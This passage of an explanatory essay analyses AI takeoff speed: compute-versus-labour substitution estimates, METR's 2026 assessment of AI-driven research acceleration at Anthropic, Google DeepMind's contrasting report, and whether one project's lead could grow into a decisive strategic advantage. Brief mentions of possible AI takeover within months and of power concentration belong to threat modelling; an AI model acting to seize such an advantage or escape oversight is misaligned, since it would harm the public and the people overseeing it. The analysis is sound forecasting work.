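Forethought concentrates on the manufacturing estimate, a σ of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. If that ceiling applied to AI, even trillions of perfect researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Forethought finds any ceiling below ten implausible because there are many ways to save compute, such as stopping experiments early or running smaller ones, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

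Forethought also points out that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in such studies, but would change by several orders of magnitude in a takeoff. The studies count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also come closer to Cobb-Douglas, perhaps because businesses find new ways to use whatever they have most of. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in weeks, while factories might need decades to adapt.

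Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. As the table shows, a value of −0.2 makes a moderate difference early in takeoff and a very large one later. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. These estimates are judgements that depend heavily on what ceiling Forethought considers plausible, which sceptics dispute.

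Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that r is much higher than Erdil and Barnett think. Most estimates measure how much less compute new methods need to match an old model. Measuring how much more compute old methods would need to match a new model might give a far larger number. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best computer programs.

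Their own median for r is about 4, though it is based on their guesses about how long human researchers would take. If γ is two thirds, r falls to 1.3 under Cobb-Douglas, and progress would still accelerate. If σ is below 1, however, even an r of 4 is not enough for progress to accelerate. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion therefore depends more on σ than on r.

### Estimates from AI labs

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how labs respond to prices. σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is large if labs can easily replace staff with chips, and zero if they need the two in fixed proportions.

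The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages came partly from company accounts and partly from sources such as job advertisements, and compute prices came from chip rental rates.

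Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways. The first uses labour and compute as inputs. The second replaces compute with "near-frontier experiments", the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, to account for experiments getting larger as models do.

| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
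| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main results could hardly be further apart. A σ of 2.58 means that labour easily replaces compute, while a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. (Negative values are impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

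The same data can support both conclusions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a lab gives each employee 30 times as much of it, and the lab's largest model needs 100 times as much as before. Compute per employee has risen 30-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is about 1.5 and the inputs look like substitutes. But a near-frontier experiment has become ten times more expensive relative to an employee, and the number of these experiments per employee has fallen by a factor of only about 3.3, so σ is about 0.5 and the inputs look like complements.

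Whitfill and Wu note that if compute alone were the right input, adding model size to the analysis should not change the result. It clearly does, which is evidence for the second version. However, the second version has worse data. Labs do not publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year, so the data cannot show how labs changed it. The first version's result is also uncertain, since calculating compute prices differently lowers its σ to 0.89.

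The assumed ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as training, rather than the assumed one third, although the two ratios may define training differently. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

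Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute limits as mixed. A lab could get much better evidence by randomly varying how much labour and compute its teams get and comparing their progress. It could do this more cheaply with AI labour, or simply ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

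Another approach skips the production function and measures how much research productivity rises when AI improves. If compute holds research back, better AI should add little. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI in spring 2026, after the index had risen about 16 points, or roughly 9% a point. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on the engineers' own estimates and leaves out the other inputs to research. But the gain per point appears to be growing, so acceleration could still begin soon.

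### Whether small experiments are enough

The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's analysis differ over whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, better software eases the limit that compute places on progress. Software that is twice as efficient lets a project run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, progress accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

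Better software does not reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments, because it makes the largest models more capable too. If such an experiment uses 1% of a project's chips, it will still use 1% after the software improves. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key crux is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones.

Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential to software progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer such experiments than before, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but the field also hired many more researchers over that period, and they may have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

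Evidence from past methods is less favourable to small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms made the main stage of training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some improvements therefore hardly show up in small models. In the extreme case, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon find algorithms that helped only at scales beyond the project's hardware, and AI would stop improving until more chips arrived.

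Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models because they expected more chips every year. With no prospect of more chips, they would have had reason to look for methods that work at the current scale, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Amdahl's law and better experiments

Some people make a simpler argument from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about speeding up one part of a process:

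maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that stays the same

If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can become at most ten times as fast. In the earlier example of a ten-day experiment, running it on chips took four days. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project could run experiments only 2.5 times as often.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that experiment compute limits how many experiments a project can run, but not how much it learns from each. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. Such an AI could more than double the speed of progress by choosing much more informative experiments, even if carrying them out takes half of the time and Amdahl's law therefore seems to limit the speed-up to two. A project that ran experiments 2.5 times as often, and learned four times as much from each,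 would progress ten times as fast.

This does answer Amdahl's law. It can also answer the CES ceiling, because making every experiment N times as valuable has the same effect as having N times as much compute, and so raises the ceiling N-fold. With ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32, so AI 2027's final multiplier of 2,000 would require experiments at least 60 times as valuable as the ones people choose. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually do far better than that. They point out that AI companies pay top researchers extremely well, which suggests that good judgement is worth a lot even when compute is scarce. But those salaries only show how much the best people add, and 60 times is well outside the human range.

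AI agents were still poor at choosing experiments in the first half of 2026. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested five agents on tasks that involved training small language models. Agents normally got three full training runs per task. In one test, they could instead divide the compute from the first two runs among experiments as they liked, and they often did worse. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex repeated its research projects on much more powerful chips. The average score automated reviewers gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, so better hardware brought no consistent gain.

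These agents were limited more by poor judgement than by a lack of compute. This fits poorly with the sceptics' expectation that compute will be the limit, and also with Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply, which depends on AI having excellent judgement. P-Zero Research's early results on research taste suggest that newer models already have better judgement. If AI's judgement keeps improving, compute will probably become the tighter limit, unless better judgement can keep making up for the shortage of compute.

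### What a compute limit means for rivals

A compute limit would make a lead of a given number of months less valuable, and the enormous gaps one can calculate from AI 2027's multipliers would not appear. With 100 times as much research labour and a ρ of −0.4, three months of research would achieve about as much as a year of human research from the same starting point, compared with two and a half years under Cobb-Douglas. Even with unlimited labour, three months would achieve less than a year and a half of human research, as long as experiments did not become more valuable.

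An automated project's pace depends on its chips whether or not experiment compute is a limit. A project with a third of the leader's chips and equally good software can run a third as many experiments and a third as many AI researchers, so it puts in a third of the research effort under either formula. It progresses about a third as fast as the leader, or somewhat faster than that if research is hard to do in parallel.

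Better software gives a project more AI researchers, who can improve the software further. But if experiment compute limits progress, those extra researchers add little, and the project's pace depends on its chips.

Suppose project A has software twice as efficient as project B's, but B has 25% more chips. Neither project copies the other or gets more chips, and r is 2 for both.

| | Compute does not limit research | Compute limits research |
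|---|---|---|
| Software progress at the start | A's software improves 13% faster than B's | B's software improves faster than A's |
| What follows | A's lead in software keeps growing | B overtakes A in effective compute after about 15 months, and in software after just under three years |

(The dates assume that A would take a year to double the efficiency of its software. If it took six months, they would come twice as soon.)

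The first column shows the case that worries Cunningham and colleagues, who write that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could lead to large differences in power. In the second column, A's early lead in software is temporary, because the long-run ratio between the two projects' software depends only on how many chips each has.

The effect of theft also depends on whether compute limits research. If it does, a follower that steals the leader's software gains a better model but hardly any extra research speed, so a leader with more chips will pull ahead again. To become a serious rival, a small project would have to keep stealing or get more chips. If compute does not limit research, the stolen software also speeds up the thief's own research, so a small project could become a serious rival after a single theft.

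## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI did much of the work at the leading labs in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how much it speeds up research. The figures people quote range from a 20% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, mainly because they describe four different quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | A well-known figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines of code per person per day | 8 times as much at Anthropic in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024 |
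| Time saved per task | How much sooner a person finishes a given task with AI | 20% slower, for open-source developers in early 2025 |
| Researcher output | How many times faster researchers would have to do everything, without AI, to achieve as much | 12 times, by Anthropic staff's own estimates in October 2026 |
| Overall capability progress | How fast a lab's models improve | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic in October 2026 |

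AI can greatly increase the amount of code researchers write while increasing capability progress much less. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The researcher writes eight times as much code in the same hours, but still plans experiments and interprets results at the old speed. If code and the rest of the work have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, the researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

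Software progress speeds up less than that, because experiments also need compute. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which makes software progress 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. If half of overall progress comes from more training compute, which grows no faster than before, the lab's models improve 1.4 times as fast.

### What eight times as much code is worth

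Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this speeds up its work. In the last quarter of 2025, each contributor to Anthropic's code added 2.5 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's eight-parameter timelines model, has estimated what this means for researcher output. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that AI does not help with the other half. The result depends surprisingly little on how easily code can substitute for other work, as one can see by solving Kwa's equations for three cases:

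| How well code substitutes for other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend most of the saved time on that other work, so they could write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

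However, this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same task, Anthropic's real increase is 4.4 times, and researcher output rises about 2.1 times.

People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that about half of the code might have very little value. By the same formula, output would then rise only about 1.6 times. Another commenter, who works with coding agents, said the agents made it quicker to test product ideas but that good ideas came about as often as before.

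Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and the figure is probably above 2. The estimate covers only coding agents, so including AI's help with choosing experiments or reading papers would raise it. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, because by Greenblatt's weights, software progress doubles only when researcher output rises by a factor of 3.5.

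### Trials and staff surveys

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure time saved. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes one from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how useful AI is now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity.

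METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the data were unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they would have had to do some of their work without AI. The tasks that remained were probably the ones on which AI helped least. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. Developers also ran several agents at once, so the time a task took from start to finish no longer showed how much of their own time they had spent on it.

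Surveys avoid that problem, but they measure what people believe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey in arguing that its AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but partly because of its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully.

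Anthropic staff have reported larger and larger gains. According to a post quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users of an earlier Anthropic model reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three, though the post's author suspected that these numbers were inflated. Engineers at the company reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026. In informal emoji polls on Slack that October, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

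The increase would be informative if people exaggerated by about the same factor each time, but the polls covered different groups and different models, and colleagues can see one another's emoji responses. METR treated the October figure as very loose evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on overall capability progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing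 data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened this to Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. These are tasks with answers that someone can grade, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

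The team's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method. Anthropic combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so the models don't all have to take the same tests. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

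| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its former rate, in one year. As Brinsa points out, the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well.

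METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 would understate its real progress.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change in the rate more likely. But Anthropic may have made unusually slow progress before October 2025, which would make any later period look fast.

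Benchmarks are also becoming less useful as a measure. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on more and more of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

At the usual pace of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, a three-month lead is a factor of 2 in effective compute. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times that pace. If a rise in the index corresponds to a fixed number of orders of magnitude, the same lead is a factor of 2.5 at 1.3 times the usual pace, 3.7 at 1.9 times, and about 8 at 3 times. These gaps are far smaller than the thousandfold gap that progress at ten times the usual pace would produce.

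### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That was still a serious alternative explanation in the spring, when Todd thought it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* documents a clear acceleration in 2024, around the time labs released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

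METR thinks factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, the team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

If the 80% refers to the extra progress, a lab moving at twice its old pace would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore make the lab's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

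One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the speed-up therefore came from people working faster with AI rather than from AI doing research by itself.

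*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for takeoff, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers, which would also protect its lead. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

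There are a few other reasons for caution. Before METR reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

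None of this suggests the main conclusion is wrong. The hidden evidence might make a stronger case than the index does, but outsiders can't check it. The public data alone support some acceleration more firmly than a doubling.

### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company must observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

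Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used data from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

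METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, it said that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

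Cotra had concluded a few days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The two positions differ less than they seem to. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI helped much, whereas METR's is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was unusually slow in that period, current progress could be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as the policy's.

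### Google DeepMind's report

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind concluded that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

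Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 29, 2026).

These statements can both be true if they refer to different quantities. AI can contribute a lot while progress stays steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster. But in October the lab credited other causes for its best result, and by late November Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit. Either the newer models contributed more to research, or the two accounts emphasize different things.

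Google DeepMind and Anthropic each measure progress with an internal index, but the indexes use different benchmarks and models, so their slopes are not directly comparable. The 88% figure describes how independently AI works, not how much time it saves. At Anthropic, too, people were still steering AI when METR estimated that progress had doubled.

Google DeepMind's position in October also resembles Anthropic's in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores had begun to rise faster for any of several possible reasons. Several newer models have since made Anthropic's trend clearer. Google DeepMind may be at an earlier stage of the same process, or it may benefit less from AI than Anthropic does. If one lab makes 1.9 years of progress each year while an equal rival makes one, it gains almost eleven months of ordinary progress on the rival every year. A real difference between the labs would therefore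 matter a lot, but the public data aren't enough to tell whether the labs differ or only their measurements do.

### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times as fast. The argument's three steps run in the opposite direction from the earlier example about code.

AI capabilities improve through both better software and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to more than double in speed for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

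This step is sound, and the range may be too low. If software provides half of overall progress, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. At the growth rates used earlier, 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from software and 0.7 from chips, it has to become 3.4 times as fast. Factors other than AI lower the estimate. If software provides half of the total, and these factors account for a fifth of the extra progress and also work through software, AI itself makes software progress only about 2.1 times as fast.

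The next step goes from software progress to labour. Researchers need compute for their experiments, and Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula. The speed-up in labour is then the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Labour speed-up if software progress doubles | If software progress triples |
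|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Greenblatt's weights | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Compute has a weight of two thirds | 8 | 27 |
| CES formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights | 5.2 | 22 |
| Equal weights, and twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would give | 2 | 4.5 |

The last row matters most for Cotra's argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab could have added chips for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experiment compute is a likely cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, Cotra's estimate for this step falls by half.

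Finally, Cotra adjusts for ideas getting harder to find, which means researchers need more and more help from AI to keep the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up would be about 10 times, but says it could be substantially higher or lower.

A simple calculation shows how uncertain that is. Suppose software used to improve threefold a year, and each doubling of software doubles the effort needed for further progress. If software progress has been twice as fast for six months, the software is √3 times better than it would have been, so further progress takes √3 times as much effort. With equal weights for labour and compute, that requires three times as much labour, so the initial speed-up of 4 becomes 12. If software progress has been three times as fast, the initial speed-up of 9 becomes 81. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits a doubling of the rate of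 software progress much better than a tripling.

Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Such a speed-up is more valuable than a team ten times as large, because people in a large team have to coordinate and wait for one another.

Cotra also notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement is weak support because such reports are unreliable and the calculated figure can vary widely. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter is much lower, at about 2.5. It covers only coding agents and an earlier period, but researchers' output would have had to quadruple in a few months for both figures to be right. The case that AI speeds up researchers more than it speeds up overall progress is strong, but 10 is only one of many plausible values for the researchers' speedup.

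### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this feedback, in which faster researchers build better AI, gives superintelligence within a year. Most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had predicted it would take longer.

Others also moved their forecasts after METR published its assessment. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

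Cotra's extrapolation depends on the acceleration continuing, which METR's main public result does not show. A straight line fitted to the scores since October 2025 can show that progress is faster than before, but not that it is still getting faster. In the example where software progress doubles, researchers' speed-up has to triple every six months just to keep the new pace. The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff rose by about that much, from 4 in spring to 12 in October. If those reports are informative at all, they are as consistent with steady progress at twice the old rate as with an approaching explosion.

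In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, because AI is already better at that research and is improving faster. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence without more chips.

For that to happen, there has to be a strong enough feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research on the same chips, and more research produces better AI. Davidson now thinks better AI adds far more labour than he had expected. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much a given amount of research improves AI, because some recent gains came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.

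Davidson's views changed least on the limits of experiment compute. A doubled pace rules out the most pessimistic views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. But compute could still become a limit later. If the CES ceiling is 5.7, for example, a two- or threefold speed-up at Anthropic would be well below it. Davidson still thinks much algorithmic progress may depend on growing scale.

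Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objects to the step from automated research to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will soon automate AI research. They think it will then have trouble learning other kinds of work, because data on that work are hard to collect. METR studied research at one AI company and has no evidence on whether AI will have this trouble.

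Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute is also relevant to whether rivals could match Anthropic's acceleration. If extra chips for experiments caused much of it, a competitor with enough money could buy the same advantage. If Anthropic's own models caused most of it, a competitor would need models about as good as those Anthropic uses internally, including unreleased ones.

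## Why leads shrink or last, and how large they are in 2026

If rivals can buy or copy whatever made Anthropic faster, its lead will not last. A small lead can become a large capability gap only if leads shrink by a smaller factor than progress speeds up. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that this would be the case, but later found a mistake in his argument.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's expectation that advanced AI would change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even in such a gradual takeoff, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

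Kokotajlo reasoned from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because navies had started to build iron-hulled steamships. He suggested that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

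No country actually got 30 years ahead. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would find secrecy easier, because it is much smaller than a national economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He imagined a leader whose one-year lead falls to six months midway through takeoff, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. (At 10 to 100 times the speed, they are actually worth 5 to 50 years, so the low end is well short of 30.)

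In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of the leader's ideas that the follower lacks and the time the follower needs to get them. He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. In this case the lead is fixed, and the capability gap equals the growth rate times the lead.

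But suppose that 90% of the cars' acceleration comes from a strong wind behind them. The follower then speeds up when the leader does, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot. The wind stands for public research, which helps every project at once.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the leading project gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and 10 from its own, and is 25 ideas ahead, a three-month lead. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, those 25 ideas amount to a lead of only nine days. The leader now gains 100 ideas a year from its own research. If the follower gains 80 from its own, the leader is 45 ideas ahead after a year, a lead of 17 days. Even if the follower gained none from its own research, the leader would need two years to regain a three-month lead.

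The result changes if the leader makes more of its discoveries in-house. The table assumes the follower always makes 80% as many in-house discoveries as the leader.

| Share of the leader's ideas found in-house | Lead in ideas after one fast year | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 17 days |
| 30% | 85 | 33 days |
| 50% | 125 | 51 days |
| 100% | 225 | 103 days |

The correction weakens Kokotajlo's argument but does not refute it. In the 10% case, research becomes ten times as fast while the lead in time shrinks only about fivefold, so the leader ends up further ahead in ideas. When a reader asked whether a decisive advantage would depend on ideas rather than time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage.

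Whether a lead shrinks therefore depends largely on when the follower speeds up. If both projects speed up at the same time because they use the same published ideas and buy the same AI tools, the lead in months shrinks. If the follower speeds up only once its own AI is as good as the leader's was when the leader sped up, the lead in months stays the same.

### Trade and sharing

Hanson expects most progress to be shared. In the 2008 debate, he argued that AI projects would settle on common standards, because projects that could exchange improvements with many others would advance faster than isolated ones. Yudkowsky thought that AI designs would differ too much for this, and that an AI able to improve itself would need little from others. Hanson has been right about the designs so far, since almost all leading models are based on the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

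Christiano argues that companies let others use their inventions because they get paid, and they can spend the money on more inventions. A leader that keeps its inventions to itself will have less revenue than rivals that sell theirs, and will fall behind in chips. A leader would need a large share of the world's spending to have more compute than all other projects combined, and Christiano thinks it would then be more like a coalition of states than a company. He agrees that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war, and that this will take less time as progress accelerates.

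Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can operate on investors' money for years. When he wrote, DeepMind was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But he came to accept that this would be harder in a booming economy, where investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might not be able to the next.

Companies can also sell a product without revealing how it works. Google does this with its search engine, and AI companies do it when they charge for access to a model but keep its weights secret. Christiano's point about revenue is therefore compatible with a lot of secrecy. However, rivals can be customers too, so a lab that sells a very good coding model speeds up research at other labs.

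The main reply to Hanson and Christiano is that a project needs others less once it automates its own research. Today each lab employs a small share of the world's researchers, so it gets many of its ideas from outside. When AI does the research, the size of a lab's workforce depends on how many copies of the AI its chips can run, and the share of discoveries it makes in-house could rise well above 10%.

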